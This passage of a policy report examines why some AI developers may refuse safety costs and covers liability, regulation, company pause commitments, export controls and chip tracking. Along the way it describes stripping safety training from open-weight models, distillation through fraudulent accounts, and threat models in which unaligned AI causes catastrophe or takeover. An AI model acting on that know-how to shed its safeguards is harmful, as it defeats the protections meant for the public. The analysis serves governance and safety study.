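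Those defences evidently work and companies of Google's size can afford them, so neither ignorance nor expense convincingly explains why Google lacked them. The test concerns misuse by outsiders, so it doesn't show whether a developer would neglect intent alignment in the same way. Still, Google is a major developer, and it had left a gap that two of its closest rivals had closed.

Better information might help customers reward careful developers. In December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index to help buyers choose between models. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index scores how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. Customers have a reason to want both. But Karnofsky's objection applies here too, because an index of refusals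 measures what a buyer can see.

### Liability, insurance and law

Courts can make developers pay for harm, which should make developers more careful. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. Liability is suited to cases like these, where the victim can be identified and the company survives to pay.

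Liability works much less well for catastrophes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, because they can lose no more than they own. The company in the valley example is worth $200 billion and risks $50 trillion of harm, so the most it could pay in a judgment would cover 0.4% of that harm. An insurer could demand precautions before insuring the company, much as fire insurers ask for sprinklers. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for this kind of catastrophe. They also couldn't pay for a global catastrophe, so they would probably exclude it from the policy.

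Laws can require precautions before anything goes wrong, and voluntary practice has shaped some of them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This may be the most important way that safe practice spreads, because laws also bind companies that would never have adopted it voluntarily.

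Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in sales could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

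These powers should matter to any developer who wants European customers, but they matter less to one who doesn't. The Act also excludes systems for purely military use and, broadly, research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a holdout could do a lot of damage without ever falling under it. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, the lowest score in its index. But the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, two months before the Commission's powers began, so we can't judge from the score whether those powers work.

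American rules are still mostly voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House ceremony for the September accord but didn't sign it (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any advanced model's release. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

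Legal pressure can also produce the wrong precautions. Redwood Research warns that a law has to name its measures in advance, favours measures that outsiders can verify, and may change under company lobbying. A developer with no interest in safety will do only what the law requires, though that might still be enough if the law is a good one.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

If safe practice were spreading quickly, the less careful developers should be catching up by now. The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A+ is worth 4.3. The index's "existential safety" category covers preparations for keeping control of much more powerful AI.

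| Company | Overall score | Overall grade since December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Same | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Lower | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Same | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | Higher | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Lower | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Same | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | Lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Lower | F | F |
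| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded before | F | F |

Of the eight companies with grades in both editions, only Meta improved, and four got worse. The weakest companies aren't catching up with the strongest, and no company does well on existential safety, the area most closely related to aligning very capable systems.

Some of the decline in these grades may reflect a harder assessment, because the institute added two indicators between editions, on military use and on how companies respond to incidents. The panel relied mainly on public documents, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, didn't answer the institute's questionnaire.

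The index contains some evidence that safe practice is spreading. Five of the nine companies have now published a safety framework, and several wrote fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The other four received a little credit for signing joint commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. That pattern fits the view that laws change the behavior of developers who don't follow other companies' example.

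Some of the low scores seem to be partly due to disbelief in the risks of frontier AI. The panel found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down these risks and sometimes dismiss them. The three low-scoring Chinese companies largely defer to their government's rules, an approach the panel called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. A lower alignment tax would do little to change either attitude, although a change in Chinese regulation might quickly affect all three companies.

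### Precautions that depend on competitors

The leading companies have made some of their own promises conditional. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in a February 2026 rewrite. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one company stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

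Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that case. It will then delay until its precautions match theirs.

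Neither promise applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless, because Anthropic wouldn't have a clear lead and not all its competitors would be safe. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a looser clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

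The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Defenders of conditional promises can reply that an unconditional pause binds only developers who were already careful. The same worry comes up in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The disagreement is partly about whether other developers would follow a leader that paused or just overtake it.

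A single refusal does more harm when other developers' promises are conditional. Suppose ten developers will each take a high-tax precaution only if the other nine do. If one refuses, none of them takes it, and the world has ten unprotected systems instead of the one it would have had if the other nine had acted regardless. In this extreme case, a developer that would have refused at any level of tax makes this tax unacceptable to the others. A low tax gives some protection against this, because developers have less reason to make a low-tax precaution conditional.

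Anthropic's clauses may soon be tested. In November 2026 it told US regulators that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expects from future models, and judged that its newest released model had not reached the threshold. If such a model is imminent, whether Anthropic's promise to delay applies depends mainly on its rivals.

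Both companies have recently done more than their clauses require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. On the same day, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), OpenAI proposed common limits on the capabilities of superintelligent AI and disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September. Leading developers will evidently bear some cost without a guarantee that everyone else will. It is harder to say how long they would continue while a careless rival overtook them, and a pause in releases doesn't stop a company from using its models internally.

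### Altered and stolen models

Each developer decides which safety measures to apply to its own model, but anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can undo that decision. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, and a thief might steal the weights of other models.

According to Guest and colleagues, by 2023 a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers were enough to remove most of the safety features from a large language model whose weights were available. Developers usually add these features late, with a small amount of extra training, so a small amount of training in the other direction can largely remove them.

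Suppose every frontier developer accepts the full alignment tax, and one of them publishes its model's weights. Many thousands of people, rather than only the frontier developers, may then be able to run a version without safeguards, and they don't need the money or skill to train the model themselves. Lowering the tax further would not stop them, because the original developer had already accepted it.

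Stripping the refusals out of a model usually produces one that obeys whoever removed them, rather than one that pursues its own goals. This is the bad principal problem again, so the main danger is misuse, limited by the abilities of open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed ones. Careless alterations could also damage the good intentions a model learned in training, so accidents remain possible.

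Developers who keep their weights private and let people use the model over the internet have more control than developers who release their weights, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safeguards through a customisation service, but the developer can watch for this and cut them off.

Open-weight models also seem to start from a lower safety standard. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. Safer practices among their developers would help ordinary users, who rarely alter the models they download, but would do much less about the small number of people who alter them on purpose.

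### Cheap substitutes and CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is perhaps the best example of a low tax that nearly everyone paid. It required countries to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. Industry found affordable substitutes. Rich countries largely ended production of CFC-11, one of the most damaging CFCs, by 1996, and the rest of the world was due to stop by 2010.

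Someone broke the ban on CFCs anyway. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or about 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production.

Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, Matthew Rigby and colleagues found in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned chemical and said it was cheaper than the legal one and made better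 foam.

After the Chinese authorities cracked down, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Most of the remaining emissions came from old foam and equipment. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below their annual level in 2014–2017.

The substitutes were cheap enough for almost every manufacturer in the world, but a small saving still tempted some foam makers. Inspections and penalties stopped them without a further fall in the price. The low price made enforcement much easier, because the authorities had to deal with a limited group of offenders instead of an entire industry.

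This violation did limited harm because damage to the ozone layer adds up gradually. Six years of extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year come to 78,000 tonnes, which is less than three months of emissions at the late-1980s peak of roughly 350,000 tonnes a year. The total harm will be somewhat greater, since illegal production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, and much of it will eventually escape. Even so, scientists expect little delay in the ozone layer's recovery as long as the illegal production doesn't resume.

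A violator of the treaty does harm in proportion to what it emits, so protecting the ozone layer depends on the sum of everyone's efforts rather than on the weakest one. The damage from a violation is roughly the yearly harm multiplied by the number of years others take to notice and stop it. For CFC-11 the yearly harm was small, so it mattered little that the violation lasted about six years.

Some dangers from AI could follow this pattern, including the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes. If one in ten developers refused the alignment tax, their systems might cause accidents, fraud and lawsuits for years without irreparably damaging the rest of society. Governments could find those developers and shut them down, as China did with the foam makers.

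The comparison fails if a single system can cause irreversible harm before anyone stops it. Detection within six months would be much faster than it was for CFC-11, but too late if the harm took six weeks. The comparison also fails if the violator is a government or has a government's protection, because outsiders then can't rely on local police to shut down the operation. Stations thousands of kilometres away could detect CFC-11 because it spread through the whole atmosphere. An AI system in a private data centre leaves no such trace, so anyone hoping to catch a holdout early would have to monitor something else, such as the chips and electricity the system needs.

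## Limiting who can build dangerous systems by controlling computing power

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres to see or limit who trains and runs powerful AI. In the simple model of holdouts, it lowers N, the number of developers able to build a dangerous system. A lower alignment tax would not persuade a developer who intends harm or doesn't believe in the risk, but compute governance could still stop them because it doesn't depend on their agreement.

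### Why chips are easier to control than software

Training an AI system takes algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to supply.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues give further reasons to focus on chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre for training frontier models can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and satellites can photograph its substations and cooling equipment. Chips can also be counted, and a government that knows how many a developer has can estimate the largest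 model that developer could train in a given time.

Running a trained model also takes chips. A holdout who steals a model doesn't need to train one, and a single server with eight high-end chips can run many of the largest open-weight models. But running a hundred thousand copies at once takes a large data centre. Controlling chips can therefore limit how many copies of a stolen model a holdout runs, though this helps little if one copy can do the damage.

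### The steps to stopping a holdout

Suppose a company plans to train a dangerous system and won't accept any alignment tax. To stop it, a government has to know where the chips are, find out about the training run, have the legal power to forbid it, cut off the computing power, and check that the company hasn't continued elsewhere. As of December 2026, governments can do some of these things.

Chip location tracking is still mostly a proposal. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could comply through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips.

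A location signal works by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early, so a chip in Beijing can't appear to be in Malaysia unless someone extracts its key.

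The chipmakers' trade association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia already offers customers a tool for monitoring their chips across data centres, and that this tool could indicate which country each chip is in. In early December, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. It looks as if the main obstacle was chipmakers' willingness to track their chips.

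Rules on reporting large training runs have relied on developers to report themselves. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model's training reaches 10^25 arithmetic operations. An American executive order of 2023 required reports above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A holdout may not report, so a government also needs information from whoever sells or rents out the chips. A US rule of November 2026 goes some way towards this by requiring chip exporters and data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

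American law requires a licence to export many advanced chips but not to train a model on them in the United States. A bill in Congress would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but that would be too late if the model can do serious harm from inside its developer's data centre.

Once a government decides to deny a holdout computing power, a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, and a chipmaker can stop further sales. But chips the holdout already owns will keep working for years. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless the owner regularly renews a digital licence, which would solve this problem for chips not yet sold.

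Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking compliance by having chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the snapshots from a sample of chips with the training that the owner had declared. If a holdout used 1% of the registered chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. Inspectors would never sample an unregistered chip, so this method depends on the register being nearly complete.

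Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits instead of requiring random ones, which could give an owner time to move incriminating equipment. Audits are also only one of about four options the Commerce Department could choose from, and it would have up to a year after the bill became law to require any of them.

### American export controls in late 2026

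Export control is the one part of this system that governments already use on a large scale. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has tightened the rules since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer, are still banned.

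Until November, Chinese companies could often rent chips they couldn't buy. The bureau had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore train models on American chips housed in Malaysia or Thailand.

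A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

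That many chips, running for a year at 40% of their top speed, could carry out nearly 10^25 operations. This is about the level at which developers must notify the EU, and around half of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. The threshold is fairly strict by the standards of today's frontier, but it wouldn't prevent a patient company from training a model that would have been among the world's best in 2023.

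The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by spreading a large order over several sites. A company might still rent slightly less than the threshold from each of ten unconnected providers. If it then used those chips together for a single training run, the sites might count as linked and the company would be breaking the rule, but someone would have to detect the link to enforce it.

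Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports exemptions for systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and for American companies operating in the five countries.

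The same rule formally ended most of the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The plan had also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, and without that control any scheme to stop holdouts is incomplete.

Congress may soon go further. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) names three bills that are candidates for the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. Together, they would track exported chips, press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on China's chipmakers, and let Congress review licences for chip sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves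 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

These controls are a flawed response to holdouts because they restrict developers by where they are headquartered rather than by how careful they are. A Chinese company that accepted the full alignment tax still couldn't buy the best chips, while a reckless American company can buy as many as it can afford. The controls lower N, but they don't target the developers most likely to deploy unsafely.

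The chip controls are also tied up with trade. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Presidents Trump and Xi left their disputes over AI chips unresolved at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. A restriction that a president can trade away isn't a very dependable safety measure. Still, the controls have led to licensing staff, customer checks and legal definitions that a government could later use for safety.

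### How quickly falling costs undo control

Even if every chip stays where it should, control weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a system costs C to train today and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor f each year. After t years it costs C / f^t. A holdout with budget B can afford it once this equals B, which takes

t = ln(C / B) / ln(f)

years. For a billion-dollar system and a holdout with $10 million, C / B is 100.

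The right value of f is uncertain. In an early example from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A tenfold fall in two years means an f of about 3.2.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This gives an f of 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3), before counting cheaper hardware. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better instruction-tuning and tools, may multiply f by about three more, to nearly 10.

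A newer estimate is much higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher examined how much computation later developers needed to match earlier models, using models from 2023 to 2025. He put the annual improvement at 16 to 60 times, including work done after the main training run. Scher warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. Part of the apparent gain may also depend on somebody else having built the expensive system first, because a follower can train on the outputs of stronger models.

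| Annual fall in cost (f) | Basis | $1 billion to $10 million | $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Better training algorithms | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | Improvements after training included | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 | Scher, low end | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | Scher, high end | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The table assumes that the holdout knows the best available methods. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods, so f may be smaller for a holdout working alone. But the holdout's budget may grow. If f is 3 and the budget doubles every year, the $10 million developer needs 2.6 years.

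The same formula gives the delay from a chip control. Denying a holdout nine-tenths of the computing power it would otherwise have delays it by ln(10) / ln(f) years, which is about two years at f = 3 and less than seven months at f = 60. Researchers' estimates of f differ by more than a factor of ten, so the same policy, enforced equally well, could help a great deal or rather little.

### Ways around the chips

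Open-weight releases can greatly shorten these periods, because a holdout can download a trained model instead of training one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average since 2023. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average over a similar period. The best open-weight models now come from China, so the seven-month estimate may be the better guide today.

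Both gaps are far shorter than the four years in the table. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, but the real gap would have to be several times larger than measured to change the conclusion. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models from less than a year earlier. No plausible chip control would cover gaming computers. To stop a holdout from obtaining a dangerous open-weight model, a government would have to prevent the model's release.

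Keeping the weights private helps, but a competitor can still learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's responses to many questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic favours tighter chip controls and competes with these companies, so it has reasons to stress the problem. Still, the numbers suggest distillation can happen on an industrial scale. Developers can counter this by checking their customers and detecting suspicious patterns of use. Chip controls help mainly by making the imitating model harder to train.

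Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would fill more than 180 data centres at the threshold in the November rule. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of American coverage, reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 in connection with $2.5 billion of diverted servers and AI technology.

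The largest current case concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not.

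More than two years after the investigation began, the government still hadn't taken that step. That is shorter than the six years of illegal CFC-11 production, but a large training run takes only months. Some of the leakage was also legal or tolerated. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department declined to enforce the Biden-era rule and hadn't replaced it.

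A given rate of leakage becomes more serious as chip production grows. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If smugglers divert a constant 1% of sales, the computing power they divert also grows 2.5-fold a year. At f = 3, what a holdout could do with a year's smuggled chips would grow about 7.5-fold a year.

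Holdouts might also avoid building a conspicuous data centre by spreading training over many ordinary ones. Small companies already train models over the internet on chips in several countries. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier training, but were growing about twenty-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. The gap would close in five years if both trends continued, but that seems doubtful because the early growth started from almost nothing and slow connections between sites leave chips idle much of the time. For the next few years, a holdout is probably more likely to split its training among a handful of medium-sized data centres, and a rule that counts linked sites together is a sensible response.

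### Falling costs help the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer gets more from the money it already spends. Concluding that compute governance only delays the day when everyone has dangerous AI ignores the performance effect, they argue.

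Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million. If training methods become ten times as efficient, the follower can train a system that used to cost $1 billion, and the leader can train one that would have cost $100 billion. The leader still has a hundred times as much effective computing power. If budgets stay the same and efficiency improves by a factor of f each year, the follower reaches each capability ln(100) / ln(f) years after the leader, which is a constant lag of 4.2 years at f = 3.

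The access effect is already visible. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 used. Only a few of those organisations were at the frontier, so N can stay small for the newest capabilities even as it keeps rising for older ones.

Controlling computing power can therefore delay developers who are behind, but it can't exclude them permanently. If careful developers have the most computing power, they reach each dangerous capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown want those developers to test their models for new dangers and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare before the capability spreads.

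How much the leader's advantage protects anyone depends on the danger. If a holdout's system can do harm only by defeating better systems run by others, the leader's permanent advantage may contain it. But a system that can design a lethal virus is just as dangerous whether or not a better one exists, unless someone has used the lead time to build defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown also consider diminishing returns. If extra computing power eventually adds little useful performance, followers will close much of the gap even with far smaller budgets.

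Leading developers may also fail to use their lead time for safety. A developer four years ahead of the holdouts has time to spend six months on safety work, but if it's racing another leader that is only weeks behind, it won't slow down just because the holdouts are distant.

### How the price of computing power affects spending on safety

Chip controls also make computing power more expensive, which changes the behaviour of developers who still have access to it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model of this that its author built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu.

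In the model, several developers compete to build a powerful AI system. Each divides its spending between performance, which makes it more competitive, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. This trade-off is the model's version of the alignment tax. The higher the parameter θ, the faster the cost of keeping a system equally safe rises as its performance improves.

When the developers are identical, the effect of cheaper computing power depends on whether safety or performance benefits more from a larger budget. Suppose every developer doubles its spending on both. If the extra safety work outweighs the extra danger from more capable systems, cheaper chips make the world safer. If θ is high, the danger grows faster than the safety work can offset it, and making chips more expensive is likely to help. People who expect alignment to become much harder as AI improves therefore have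 more reason to support restricting computing power, whether or not this stops any holdouts.

Safety tends to be highest when one developer is so far ahead that it can take precautions without losing the race. It is lower when competitors are evenly matched, and can be lower still when one is slightly ahead, because those behind may cut safety to catch up. Chip controls that put a rival many years behind may therefore make the leader more careful, but weaker controls that turn an even race into a narrow lead might make the rival more reckless.

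Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer isn't always wise either, because its competitor may take more risks to keep up. The exception, which is relevant to holdouts, is when the competitor believes there is almost no risk of disaster. Helping the careful developer is then typically better, because such a competitor was going to spend little on safety anyway and has little caution to abandon.

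The model's co-author concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and suspects that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would work much better. This seems right, at least for developers who respond to prices. The discounts would reward them for paying the alignment tax, and so raise W, the highest tax a developer is willing to accept. Export controls based on nationality don't offer this reward.

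### Concentrated power and states that refuse

The same features that make chips controllable would give whoever controls them a lot of power. A government that decides who may train advanced AI could favour its allies, protect established companies from competition, or keep the best systems for itself. Better alignment makes this worse if the people in charge mean harm.

This objection is serious for a general licence for computing but weaker for controls on a few hundred very large clusters, because most people and companies will never train a frontier model. Lawmakers could write the conditions into law, let developers appeal to a court, and require two or more independent authorities to agree before anyone switched off a data centre. These safeguards wouldn't help much against a government willing to ignore its own laws, but such a government could seize data centres even without compute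 governance. A register of chips would at least let other countries see what it had.

The harder problem is keeping the controls narrow as costs fall. If f is 3, a rule meant to stop a capability that takes a $100 million training run today will have to cover runs costing about $1.2 million in four years. Bernardi and colleagues warn that rules based on a fixed capability would cover ever smaller developers and perhaps eventually individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They think rules that apply only to the most capable current systems may remain feasible. Those rules would stop covering a dangerous capability once it had fallen behind the frontier, so a government eventually has to choose between intrusive controls and accepting that the capability will spread.

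Domestic licensing will not stop a holdout that is itself a state. Export controls can slow such a state down if it depends on foreign chips, as China still does to some extent. But China has stockpiled chips, rents others abroad and is building its own chip industry. American controls probably encourage that industry, so they may reduce future American leverage. An estimate of how much the controls delay China now therefore does not show how long they will keep working.

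The United States is in an even better position to refuse, because American companies design most of the chips and own many of the largest data centres. The November rule largely exempts them. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the industry and could in theory withhold them, but all three rely on American protection or trade, and it's hard to imagine them risking that to enforce a safety standard.

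Two rival states could agree to limits that neither would accept alone. Tracking chips and inspecting training runs would make such an agreement more credible, because each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Both governments must want limits, and they probably need to set up the agreement before either has a large lead. If one refuses, the other can try to coerce it or sabotage its data centres, or rely on its own aligned systems to withstand whatever its rival builds.

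## Whether a majority with aligned AI can withstand one unaligned system

Once a holdout deploys an unaligned system, the outcome depends on whether everyone else can keep it from doing irreversible harm. The simple model represents this risk as d, the probability that an unsafe deployment causes a catastrophe. Christiano and Bensinger disagreed about this risk in a 2022 online exchange.

Christiano wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI would. People using it could then reasonably expect to withstand a conflict with a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. Aligned systems would also advance alignment research and help negotiate and enforce agreements between AI companies. Christiano therefore thinks researchers should aim for competitive alignment, which means methods that produce systems about as capable and cheap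 as the best unaligned ones.

Bensinger replied that competitiveness isn't the main issue. He thinks that even if developers could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of human-level AI, they would still have to stop everyone else immediately or die, because otherwise some unaligned system would find a way to kill everyone. Equal capability doesn't solve the problem, he wrote, "when attackers are advantaged". For example, two countries with identical nuclear arsenals can destroy each other's cities but can't use their missiles to save their own.

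Christiano answered that vulnerability increases gradually. He argued that terrorists can't currently kill everyone, and that although this will get easier with time, it won't suddenly become possible. He expects society to respond as the risk grows, by developing protection against particular weapons and by using laws and treaties to restrict access to them. Where narrow agreements can't work, he expects broader ones, and eventually perhaps a strong world government. He also thinks that if competitive alignment succeeds, people who cause harm on purpose will be a bigger part of the remaining problem than misaligned AI.

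Christiano also objected to Bensinger's five years. He prefers to measure time by how much thinking gets done. If aligned AI systems do most of the thinking, five calendar years might contain as much thought as many centuries do now, and people would have had all of it to draw on in preparing their defences.

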